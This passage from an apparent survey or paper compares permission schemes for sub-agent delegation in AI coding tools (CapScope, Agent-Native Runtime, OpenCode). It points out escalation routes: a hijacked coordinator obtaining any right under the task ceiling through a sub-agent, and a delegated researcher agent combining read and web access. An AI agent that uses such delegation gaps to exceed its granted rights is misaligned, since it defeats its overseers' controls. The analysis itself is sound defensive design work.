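*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, the only one of these designs with a reported implementation in a coding tool. First, a model predicts what the whole task will need, and the host checks the prediction and uses it to set an upper limit on the task's rights. When the main agent delegates, it proposes rights for the sub-agent in the same tool call. The sub-agent runs as a separate process with its own list of rights, and CapScope checks its tool calls against that list.

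CapScope deliberately departs from the central rule by letting a main agent that can only read start a sub-agent that can write, as long as the task's ceiling includes writing. In effect, the ceiling replaces A(parent) in the formula. This would settle the dispute in OpenCode over whether a coordinator that can't edit may delegate edits. However, a hijacked coordinator can obtain any permission under the ceiling through a sub-agent, so a generous prediction at the start weakens every later limit.

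Agent-Native Runtime, the prototype in *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026), takes a similar approach. A file written in advance lists each agent's tools and limits the number of sub-agents and the depth of delegation. In a sample file, the coordinator can't open web addresses but may delegate to a researcher that can. The researcher can also read files, so it has both of the rights that the debugger and searcher could misuse only in combination.

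Neither Claude Code nor Codex documents a general rule that a sub-agent may have only the rights its parent has. OpenCode enforces a small part of this rule by applying a parent's ban on editing to its sub-agents.
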